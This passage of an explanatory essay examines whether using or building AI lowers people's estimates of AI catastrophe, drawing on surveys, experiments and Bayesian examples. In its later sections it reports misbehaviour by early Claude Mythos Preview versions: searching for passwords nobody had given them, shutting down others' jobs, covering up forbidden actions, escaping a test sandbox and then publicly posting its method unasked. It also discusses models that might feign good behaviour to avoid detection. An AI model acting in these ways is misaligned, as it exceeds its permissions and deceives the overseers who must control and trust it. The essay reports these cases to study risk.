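The other result, from their own survey, is more relevant to the question. About half of the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Expecting AI to become very powerful could produce both attitudes, much as it did for Yudkowsky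 once he had studied the risks. However, these are group averages, so the researchers who wanted speed may not have been the ones who worried about extinction.

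## Do estimates fall among people who use AI tools or build AI?

Estimates may fall among people who use AI tools or build AI, but nobody has shown that they do. People who often use AI tend to be more positive about it, and in one randomised experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. But no published study appears to have tracked the same people's enthusiasm for AI and their estimates of catastrophe over time.

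### What would have to be true

The claim is that a person's catastrophe estimate falls because they have come to enjoy AI tools or their own AI work, and not because they have learned something about the danger. Suppose a programmer puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, spends six happy months working with a coding agent, and then puts it at 10%. To blame the enjoyment, researchers would need to establish four things:

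1. She had the same event and the same period in mind both times.
2. Similar people who didn't take up the tool lowered their estimates less, or not at all.
3. Her enthusiasm grew before her estimate fell.
4. Nothing she learned in those six months accounts for the fall.

The last is the hardest, because people also learn about an AI tool by using it. She may have noticed that the agent usually does what she asks, which has at least some bearing on how dangerous AI is.

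Most of the available surveys don't meet even the first condition. They question people once, and they usually ask whether AI will be good or bad for society instead of asking for a probability.

### Frequent users like AI more, but still worry

The most detailed recent figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. The table shows the share of respondents in the June–July survey who expected AI's impact over the next ten years to be negative. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it a few times at most, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

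| Negative impact expected on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The first row seems to support the claim well, but the last two don't. If liking AI made all its dangers seem smaller, heavy users should also be less worried about jobs and privacy. Some difference appears when we exclude people who weren't sure, because non-users were more often unsure than heavy users. Among those with an opinion, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected harm to jobs, while 64% and 31% expected harm to the US overall, a much larger gap.

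Heavy users may rate AI more favorably overall simply because they see more benefits to weigh against the harms. In the February–March survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

(The gap between light users and non-users is also not very stable. In the earlier survey, the two groups were about equally negative about AI's impact on the US, at 47% and 46%, and only heavy users stood out, at 34%.)

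Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asking how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, including fake election photos, robot caregivers and robots becoming conscious. People who used an AI writing tool were 0.26 points less worried on a 7-point scale, after controlling for gender, education, trust in science and other factors. They were also 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI further, a much larger difference.

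None of those questions was about extinction, but a June 2025 poll of 1,112 American adults did ask about it (YouGov, 2025). It found that 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 37% in March. YouGov didn't break down that answer by AI use, so the published results don't show whether people who use AI are less concerned about extinction. They were less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society: 27% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected this, compared with 47% of all adults, which implies about 56% among everyone else.

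An earlier poll weakly suggests the opposite. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 36% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Knowing about AI doesn't mean using or liking it, and worried people may read more about it. Still, if familiarity generally made people less worried about extinction, the figure for the more knowledgeable group should have been below average.

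### More users and more worry

AI use has spread quickly in the United States without making the public more favourable towards AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the question's wording had changed slightly. Users mostly found chatbots helpful. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and one in twenty said they hurt it. But 40% of adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to do good.

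Young adults are the hardest group to reconcile with the claim. They stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of those under 30 expected it to harm society, a larger share than in any older group. Pew Research Center has also asked since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in one year, although more people considered themselves knowledgeable about AI than in 2024.

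These trends show that wider use isn't enough to make a population less worried, but using AI could still make individuals less worried than they would otherwise be. A 25-year-old who enjoys ChatGPT might be less worried than she would have been without it, but still more worried than she was in 2021 because she has spent five years reading about job losses and deepfakes.

Selection also affects every comparison between users and non-users, because people who already like the sound of AI are more likely to try it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) acknowledges that its own analysis of Pew data can't distinguish whether use shapes attitudes or attitudes shape use, because the survey was taken at one time.

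### The same Danes before and after ChatGPT

To see how much of the difference comes from selection, we need to know what people thought before they started using AI tools. For *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in central Denmark in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare. In 2024, they surveyed 5,899 of the same people again and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. About one in five said they had.

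| | Saw greater benefits, 2022 | Saw greater benefits, 2024 | Saw greater risks, 2022 | Saw greater risks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Did not | 35.1% | 29.3% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

Selection could explain the whole difference in favourable views between users and non-users. The people who went on to use ChatGPT were already 26 percentage points more likely to see greater benefits before they could have tried it. Two years later the gap was still 26 points, because both groups had become less favourable by the same amount. The share who saw greater risks grew slightly more among users. A survey taken only in 2024 could have made it look as if using ChatGPT had made people much more positive about AI.

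Isaksen and colleagues are more inclined to think that ChatGPT changed people's minds, because they compared people who started with the same answer. Among those who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of later users saw greater benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. Those who already saw greater benefits were also more likely to keep that view if they had used ChatGPT (71% compared with 52%). This is compatible with the equal falls in the table, because more of the users started out favourable. A smaller proportion of them changed their minds, but this still lowered the users' figure by as many percentage points.

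Comparing people who gave the same starting answer doesn't fully remove selection, though. Of two people who say "don't know," one may be curious about AI and the other may distrust computers, and the curious one is more likely to open a ChatGPT account. Isaksen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but not for curiosity.

The Danish data are also only indirect evidence about catastrophe estimates, because people were judging AI in hospitals and clinics. Their average age was 65, and only 13% of the users said they used ChatGPT often. But unlike the American surveys, the Danish study has a measurement from before people started using ChatGPT.

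The Annenberg surveys could provide similar evidence for the United States. The researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, four months apart, and could check whether those who started using AI in between became less negative, but their report gives the change only for everyone together. The share expecting a negative impact on the US fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

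Studies that follow the same people also have a weakness, because some participants drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes a study that started in 2023 with interviews of 23 people about AI in museums and had 19 left by 2026. One of those who withdrew had been among the most strongly opposed to AI, so the group would have looked more accepting in later years even if nobody had changed their mind. Repeated interviews may also have encouraged people to tell a coherent story of personal growth.

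### What happens when researchers assign the tool

Random assignment solves the problem of selection because participants don't choose whether to use AI. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age UK adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly assigned 504 participants to be encouraged to use ChatGPT and 537 to be told not to. Both groups improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The whole survey typically took about 28 minutes.

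Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and to society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted the opposite when they registered their plans. They expected people who saw what ChatGPT could do to fear for their jobs and turn against it.

This is the best evidence that using AI can lower something close to a catastrophe estimate. After half an hour of office work with AI, participants agreed less that AI threatens humanity, without reading any arguments about AI's safety. But weaker agreement isn't the same as a lower probability of extinction, and participants responded minutes after the tasks, so the change may not last.

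The experiment also doesn't show why people's views changed. They may have enjoyed getting help with a tedious email and felt better about AI in general, as the affect heuristic predicts. Or they may have noticed ChatGPT making mistakes and concluded that it was too limited to be a threat. In that case they would have learned something, but about a 2023 chatbot. Current AI agents can do far more, and using one for half an hour might have the opposite effect.

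*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 participants, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. Those who did enjoyed the chatbot more and feared it less, but also became more critical and realistic about its abilities. They became less afraid of AI in concrete areas such as medicine, but their fears about more abstract or speculative uses didn't reliably change, and neither did their hopes for what AI could do for society.

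Human extinction is a highly speculative risk, so this result counts against the claim. It also conflicts somewhat with the British finding about threats to humanity. The British participants used ChatGPT for real tasks instead of chatting with it, which may have made a stronger impression. The British study also had nearly five times as many participants, and this one, with 220, could easily have missed a small effect.

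The British experiment also suggests that people can like AI and still expect it to do harm. The people who used ChatGPT felt better about AI but also became more supportive of left-wing social policies. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about others who would lose out.

### People who build AI

There is less evidence about people who build AI. In another survey, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. So working in technology doesn't seem to make people much less concerned about extinction. But most technology workers have never trained an AI model, and the question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

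A difference in estimates between AI developers and other people would be hard to interpret, because it could come from who joins and leaves AI companies. Suppose that, of 100 computer science graduates, 50 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 50 put it at 20%. AI companies hire 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, since the worried graduates are less keen to apply. The average estimate is then 5.6% inside the companies and 16.4% outside. If half the worried employees later resign, the average inside falls to 4%. Nobody has changed their mind, but it looks as if working on AI makes people optimistic, and more so the longer they stay.

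Selection could also raise risk estimates. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer, so employees at a company that recruits many of them could give higher estimates than members of a university department. We can therefore learn little from comparing employers unless we know what people believed when they were hired.

### Toxicologists and their chemicals

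Toxicologists are the closest earlier parallel to people who build AI. They are technical experts, many work for the companies whose products they assess, and psychologists have studied how they judge risk. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States and the general public. Toxicologists employed by industry viewed chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

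That result could have the same explanations as a gap in estimates between people at AI companies and people at universities. Toxicologists who think chemicals are mostly safe may prefer to work for chemical companies. Industry toxicologists may see safety data that others don't. Or a salary and friendly colleagues may gradually make the company's products seem safer to them.

A later study came closer to measuring feelings. Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of the British Toxicological Society in 1999 and found the usual inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They then asked the toxicologists to quickly rate 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin, second-hand smoke and dioxin in food, from bad to good, and to judge the risk of exposure to each item at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator.

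The tiny dose helps separate toxicologists' feelings from their knowledge. Benzene is generally much more dangerous than aspirin, so a toxicologist who calls benzene bad and risky may just know the facts. But at a hundredth of the level of concern, the risk from either should be close to zero, and feelings about the two substances shouldn't matter. Yet they seemed to matter, because for 95 of the 97 respondents, the substances they rated as worse also tended to be the ones they considered riskier at this dose. The median correlation between goodness and risk was −0.50.

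Knowledge might still explain some of these judgments. Toxicologists disagree about whether some carcinogens have a safe level, and one who thinks they don't would have reason to worry more about a trace of dioxin than a trace of aspirin. However, the toxicologists whose risk judgments followed their feelings most closely also tended to have the strongest inverse relation between risk and benefit in the first task, which suggests that some experts rely on feeling more than others do.

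If toxicologists judge partly by feeling, despite having animal experiments and decades of data on exposed workers, AI researchers probably do so too when they estimate the chance of extinction. But the toxicology study compared chemicals rather than periods in a career, so it doesn't show whether a chemist who comes to enjoy working with benzene starts to think it is safer.

### What people say changed their minds

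Personal accounts of changed estimates can suggest a cause but can't establish one, and people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

One of the best-known accounts from someone who helped build AI is of growing worry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did, because AI had improved faster than he expected. He described a change in when he expected such AI to arrive, which made him more afraid of catastrophe, rather than a change in how much he liked AI.

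Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, became alarmed in the months after ChatGPT's release. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he wrote that they find it hard to accept that their work may be dangerous, because doing so means questioning the value of that work and their own part in it. This is close to the claim about builders, and Bengio has decades of experience as one. But his own worry rose despite that difficulty, and the motive he describes, a wish to think well of oneself, could influence even someone who found the work boring.

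Isaksen and colleagues report a change in the other direction, which prompted their Danish study. Some members of a panel of patients and relatives at a diabetes clinic said that ChatGPT had impressed them and that they had changed their view of AI after first using it. They described their general view and gave no probabilities. They said their view changed because they were impressed, which could mean either that they enjoyed ChatGPT or that they had found out what it could do.

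Whether someone's view of AI improves or worsens is a poor guide to what changed it. Hinton and the Danish patients were all struck by how capable AI had become, but the patients thought better of AI as a result, while Hinton became more afraid of it.

### Telling the explanations apart

If an AI developer's estimate is lower than other people's, or falls over time, there are at least four possible reasons. Each would leave different traces:

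| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Optimists choose AI work | Developers' estimates were already low before they started |
| Developers learn real facts | Estimates fall equally among people who learn the same facts, whether or not they enjoy the work |
| Income and colleagues influence belief | Estimates change when people change employer, even if they do the same work |
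| Affect lowers the estimate | Estimates follow enjoyment, even when the work, the employer and the facts stay the same |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same person. The first has the strongest evidence, at least for users, because the 26-point gap among the Danes existed before ChatGPT did. The experiments with chatbots suggest that use itself also has some effect, but they can't separate affect from learning. *Between AI fear and digital agency* proposes a sense of control as another partial explanation. In its online experiment with 1,800 people, those who were more comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI.

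The first and third explanations also make it hard to trust the estimates developers report. An employee who privately thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe may give a lower figure in front of colleagues or investors, and Hinton felt he had to leave Google before speaking freely. An anonymous survey would reduce this problem, but not the slower influence of spending every day with people who think the work is safe.

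To isolate affect, researchers would have to vary how much people enjoy an AI tool while keeping constant what they learn about it. For example, they could give everyone the same AI model for a month, half with a pleasant interface and half with a slow, irritating one. They would ask for catastrophe estimates before and after, and ask how capable and obedient the model seemed. If both groups gave the same answers about the model but the group with the pleasant interface lowered its estimates more, enjoyment would be the most likely cause.

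## When is a lower estimate justified, and how can people check their own?

People are right to lower their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe when they learn something that would be more likely if AI were heading for a safe outcome than for disaster. How far they lower it should depend on how much more likely that evidence would be. A good experience with an AI tool usually justifies only a small reduction, and it can also indicate abilities that make AI more dangerous.

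### Six good months with a coding agent

Suppose the programmer's estimate falls from 20% to 5%, instead of to 10%, after her six months with a coding agent. The agent was helpful and well behaved throughout. Did she learn enough to justify the larger drop?

To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she also needs to know how likely six such months would be in a world heading for safety and in a world heading for catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 95% and 85%, though nobody has measured them. The second is high because companies want their agents to be pleasant and reliable in either world, and because the danger may come from later, more powerful systems or from systems that behave well until they have a reason not to.

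Now picture 1,000 worlds. At her starting estimate, 200 of them are heading for catastrophe, and she has six good months in 170 of those (85%). The other 800 are heading for safety, and she has six good months in 760 of those (95%). So she has good months in 930 worlds, of which 170 end in catastrophe:

0.20 × 0.85 / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.17 / 0.93 ≈ 18%

Her experience justifies a fall from 20% to about 18%.

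An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Since 19 is 4.75 times 4, a fall from 20% to 5% would require her experience to be 4.75 times as likely in the safe world as in the catastrophic one. This is called the likelihood ratio, and hers was actually 95/85, or about 1.12.

| Chance of six good months in the safe world | Chance in the catastrophic world | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
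|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 18% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 14% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 10% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 5% |

So 5% is right only if she thinks four out of five programmers like her would have had a noticeably worse time in a world heading for catastrophe.

She can also ask whether the six good months surprised her. If good months would lower her estimate, bad months would have to raise it, and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was, must equal her original 20%. In the first row, good months were 93% likely and lower her estimate to 18%, while bad months would have raised it to 43%, so the weighted average is 20%. But if good months that were 93% likely lowered her estimate to 5%, bad months would have had to raise it above 200%. Even if bad months would have made her certain of catastrophe, she can't justify falling from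 20% to 5% after good months that she had thought more than 84% likely.

Over the six months, the same model did hundreds of similar tasks for the same person, so the tasks are not independent evidence. After the model has behaved well in 50 of them, she learns very little from the fifty-first. If the tasks were independent, 14 observations with a ratio of 1.12 each would be enough to lower her estimate to 5%.

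### Why a more useful AI can be more dangerous

The programmer has learned that the agent behaves well and that it is very capable. She likes it mostly for its capability, which can increase both benefit and danger.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead offered the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

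In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the model's hacking skill was an unintended result of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. In one test, Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

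The benefits came quickly. By late May, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, partly because the reports were recent and partly because the maintainers were overloaded. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker with a similar model could easily find it and exploit it.

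Outside researchers confirmed part of this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), mainly in developing attacks from known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so people may have found more flaws because they spent more on looking. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that the model finds flaws better than its rivals do.

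Hacking skill is very different from human extinction, but Anthropic reasoned similarly about the danger of the model acting against people's intentions. In the system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow. People also give it more freedom and check its work less.

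The programmer would probably have liked Mythos Preview more than its predecessor, and with good reason. But if she had lowered her estimate of the risk because she liked the model, she would have done the opposite of the company that built it, which raised its estimate.

If she counts the agent's good behaviour as evidence, she has to count its capability too. Suppose an agent this capable, this early, is 50% likely in the world heading for catastrophe and 40% likely in the safe one, because fast progress leaves less time to make AI safe. If capability and good behaviour are independent within each world, what she saw over the six months is 42.5% likely in the catastrophic world (0.85 × 0.50) and 38% likely in the safe one (0.95 × 0.40). Her estimate should then rise slightly, from 20% to 22%. These numbers are also invented, and someone who thinks fast progress makes AI safer would choose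 different ones.

### The case for a lower estimate

There are better arguments for a lower estimate than the programmer's enjoyment, and some of them could justify a large fall.

One concerns what she believed at the start. Her 20% may have rested on the idea that AI agents would misread instructions, or pursue goals of their own, as soon as they could act on real computers. If so, six good months would have been unlikely in the catastrophic world she had in mind, and a fall to 10% or even 5% could be right. The figure of 85% suits someone who always expected today's agents to behave well. She might also realise that she took the 20% from a podcast and never had much reason for it. Correcting it would then be reasonable, but the coding agent wouldn't be what justified the change.

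Daily use can also reveal facts that tests miss. Anthropic learned from internal use that early versions of Mythos Preview posed more risk than it had realised. Its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the models sometimes took reckless shortcuts. For example, they searched for passwords that nobody had given them, and one took down other researchers' jobs when asked to stop a single job. A critic who has never worked with an agent lacks this kind of knowledge. Experience revealed a greater risk in this case, but it could equally show that a feared behaviour hardly ever happens.

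The argument is strongest when it draws on far more experience than one person can have. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that its earlier models were used so widely that someone would have noticed warning signs if they had been consistently pursuing harmful goals. It treats the absence of such signs as evidence that Anthropic's methods tend not to produce models with such goals. Anthropic gives this past experience less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in capability was larger. It also acknowledges that a model with harmful goals would leave a clean record if it behaved well to avoid being caught, although it thinks it very unlikely that its earlier models were doing this.

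Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, disagrees about what the same good behaviour shows, saying in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic superficially trained away behaviour that should have served as a warning. The two sides largely agree that the final model behaves well, but they disagree about the likelihood ratio. If training can hide bad goals as easily as it removes them, good behaviour is about equally likely whether the model's goals are good or bad, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

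The programmer's record adds little to Anthropic's. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early versions covering up forbidden actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At that rate, if she ran 20 sessions on each of 130 working days, she would have less than a 0.3% chance of meeting such a case, and she might not notice it. Her record was therefore almost certain to look clean. She could learn more about rare failures by reading the published reports for an afternoon than by coding for another six months.

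Better tools may also help researchers make AI safe. If agents can do years of safety research before anyone builds a truly dangerous system, catastrophe becomes less likely, and a programmer who has watched an agent double her output has some reason to expect this. But the same agents speed up work on more powerful AI, so the effect on risk depends on which kind of work gains more, and she can't judge that from her own productivity. Anthropic, writing about its own security incidents, calls alignment "unsettled science" and says it must mature faster than capabilities.

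### Which judgment should change?

Some good news about AI has no bearing on the probability of an AI catastrophe, even when it is true and important. It may affect the total risk of catastrophe from all causes, or only whether AI is worth having.

| What the programmer learns | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Agents rarely act against instructions, even when nobody is watching | Probability of AI catastrophe |
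| AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up work on stronger AI | Probability of AI catastrophe |
| AI helps to prevent pandemics or nuclear war | Total risk |
| AI cures diseases and makes her job more enjoyable | Whether AI is worth the risk |

A lower probability of AI catastrophe also lowers the total risk and makes AI more worthwhile, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The argument about other threats can matter a great deal, depending on a person's initial estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other threats together have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe without AI, and that AI would halve this to 3%. If AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with AI is about 22% (1 − 0.80 × 0.97, treating the threats as independent), far more than the 6% without it. If AI's own chance is 2%, the total is about 5%, so building AI makes the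 world slightly safer. In both cases, considering the other threats doesn't change the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

Benefits such as cures for diseases are a reason to accept a given risk, but they don't reduce it. A low estimate also doesn't settle whether to build AI, since someone who puts the risk at 5% may think that is far too high to accept.

Anthropic made two separate judgments about Mythos Preview. It described the risk of the model's own actions leading to serious harm as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it judged that the model's benefits, especially for defending software, justified the risks. A company has obvious reasons to judge its own product favourably, and "very low" may be too optimistic. But because Anthropic stated the risk separately, a reader can dispute that estimate without first arguing about the benefits.

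### Estimates raised by fear or dislike

The same test applies to people whose estimates go up. Suppose a colleague of the programmer also starts at 20%, then moves to 50% after reading that an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox, a computer meant to be sealed off from the internet. His odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, which is justified only if the incident is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

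The details make this hard to defend. The tester had told the model to try to escape and to send a message if it succeeded. The researcher got the email while eating a sandwich in a park, which makes the story memorable but has no bearing on the risk. More worryingly, the model then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. But a careful company in a safe world would also run such tests, and find and publish some alarming results. If news like this is 60% likely in the catastrophic world and 40% likely in the safe one, the colleague's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

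Dislike can mislead in the same way. Someone may resent AI because they have lost work to it or because it has filled their inbox with bland emails. These harms are real and count against AI in judging whether it is worth having, but they are very little evidence about the risk of extinction. Dislike of a company is relevant to that risk only if it is based on something like the company's record of ignoring safety problems.

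People can re-examine their alarm as well as their enthusiasm. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, re-examined his after critics called his video about Mythos Preview too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question and went through the arguments.

### Can people correct for their own feelings?

People can't reliably tell by introspection whether a feeling has influenced them. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 experts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 118 students. The test measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Both groups tended to think they were less biased than the average person, but how biased they thought they were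 didn't correlate with how much confirmation bias they showed.

Training seemed to help both groups, who showed less confirmation bias after a 40-minute session with an explanation of biases and a group exercise. But the researchers compared scores from before and after the same session, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the test.

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 participants and found that training reduced cognitive bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, which is a small effect. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods. Longer courses may do better. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report that a semester-long class greatly reduced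 some biases for up to 16 months.

It is less clear that any of this helps outside the classroom. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that tested whether training still worked after at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether it carried over to a different setting. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life. The 12 studies covered 14 biases, not including the affect heuristic. The checks below are therefore sensible precautions, supported at best by indirect evidence.

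### Six checks

People can check a lower estimate by naming the fact that changed it. The programmer should be able to finish the sentence "I went from 20% to 5% because I learned that...", and then ask how likely she would have been to learn it if the world were heading for catastrophe. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

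The best support for this check comes from research on "consider the opposite", a technique in which people ask themselves why their first judgment could be wrong. Korteling and colleagues report that it has reduced various biases, whereas merely learning that biases exist has not been enough. The check can still fail, because a clever person can usually find a fact to explain a change that came from a feeling. The likelihood ratio helps by showing how large a change the fact justifies. For example, "the agent was honest with me" may be true but justify a change of only two percentage points.

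**People can check their estimate by judging the risk before they read about the benefits**, because reading about benefits lowered risk ratings a little in the vignette experiments. Reading about the risks first without judging them could backfire. *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, by Bergus, Levin and Elstein, found that people may think less of a low-risk medical treatment when they learn about its risks after its benefits. The last thing they read seems to have counted for more. The study found no effect of order for high-risk treatments. In *Understanding the effect of information presentation order*, a 2018 eye-tracking study, people who saw a treatment's risks first spent relatively less time on its benefits. Since no order is neutral, the programmer should write down a number for the risk before she turns to the benefits, and change it later only for a reason she can name.

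**Noting one's mood** next to an estimate takes a few seconds. If the programmer writes notes such as "great week with the agent", after a year she could see whether her estimates follow her moods. But there is little evidence that noticing a mood removes its influence. In Schwarz and Clore's experiments, it made a difference only to people in bad moods, and hers is good. Her enthusiasm is also about AI itself, so she can't dismiss it as easily as a mood caused by the weather.

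**Returning to the question after a delay.** In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) asked students eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Three weeks later, 140 of them answered again and were told to give different answers. The first answers were typically off by about 23 percentage points and the second by 24, but averaging the two reduced the error slightly, to 22. It is unclear whether the delay mattered, because students who gave their second answer immediately also gained from averaging.

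Averaging two estimates made at different times reduces errors from guesswork more than errors from feelings. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, but if a programmer is just as enthusiastic about her coding agent three weeks later, both of her estimates will err in the same direction. She would learn more by making the second estimate after a week in which the agent kept breaking her code. If she has learned something important since the first estimate, she should use the newer one instead of an average.

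People who have given the same number for years may gain nothing from asking themselves again. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, had participants estimate how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each person's answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, but averaging across different people still did. People estimating p(doom) would do best to ask others who don't share their employer or their enthusiasm, since friends at the same company may all be wrong in the same way.

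**A dated record makes estimates easier to compare.** The case for keeping one rests on common sense. Without it, the programmer may remember her old 20% as "maybe 10%", or forget that it covered this century while her new 5% covers the next ten years. She can write down the event, the period, the number and her main reasons. Waiting to see whether the estimate was right isn't practical, but she can add predictions that she will be able to check, such as a 10% chance of catching the agent hiding a mistake within a year. If events keep surprising her in the same direction, something is wrong with her picture of AI.

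**People can check their estimate by judging each step to catastrophe separately.** Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to attempt something harmful separately from how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose the programmer's 20% came from three steps: an 80% chance that someone builds an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a 50% chance that it would then try to do something catastrophic, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. Her six months bear mainly on the middle step. To reach 5% by changing that step alone, she would have to lower it from 50% to 12.5%. If she also raised the first step to 90% and the last to 60% because of the agent's ability, the middle one would have to fall to about 9%, which she may find she doesn't believe.

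Splitting up an estimate can introduce errors of its own. A feeling can influence every step, and if it lowers each of these three by a fifth, the product falls by almost half, to about 10%. The result will also be too low if she leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons. The method is more useful for finding out which belief changed than for arriving at a correct number.

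### Relief is not a sign of error

Someone who loses sleep over a 20% chance of catastrophe can feel better without lowering the estimate, for example by reading less news about AI, spending more time with friends, or working to reduce the risk. People with a family history of heart disease often learn to live calmly with the same odds that once frightened them. Coping in these ways may also make it easier to be honest about the estimate, because the person no longer needs it to be low.

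Distrusting a lower estimate just because it is comforting would also be a mistake. People can believe something because it brings relief, which is a good reason to check the belief, but the relief doesn't affect whether the belief is true. If the frightened colleague goes back over the sandbox story, lowers his estimate from 50% to 27% and sleeps better that night, sleeping better is no reason to go back up to 50%.
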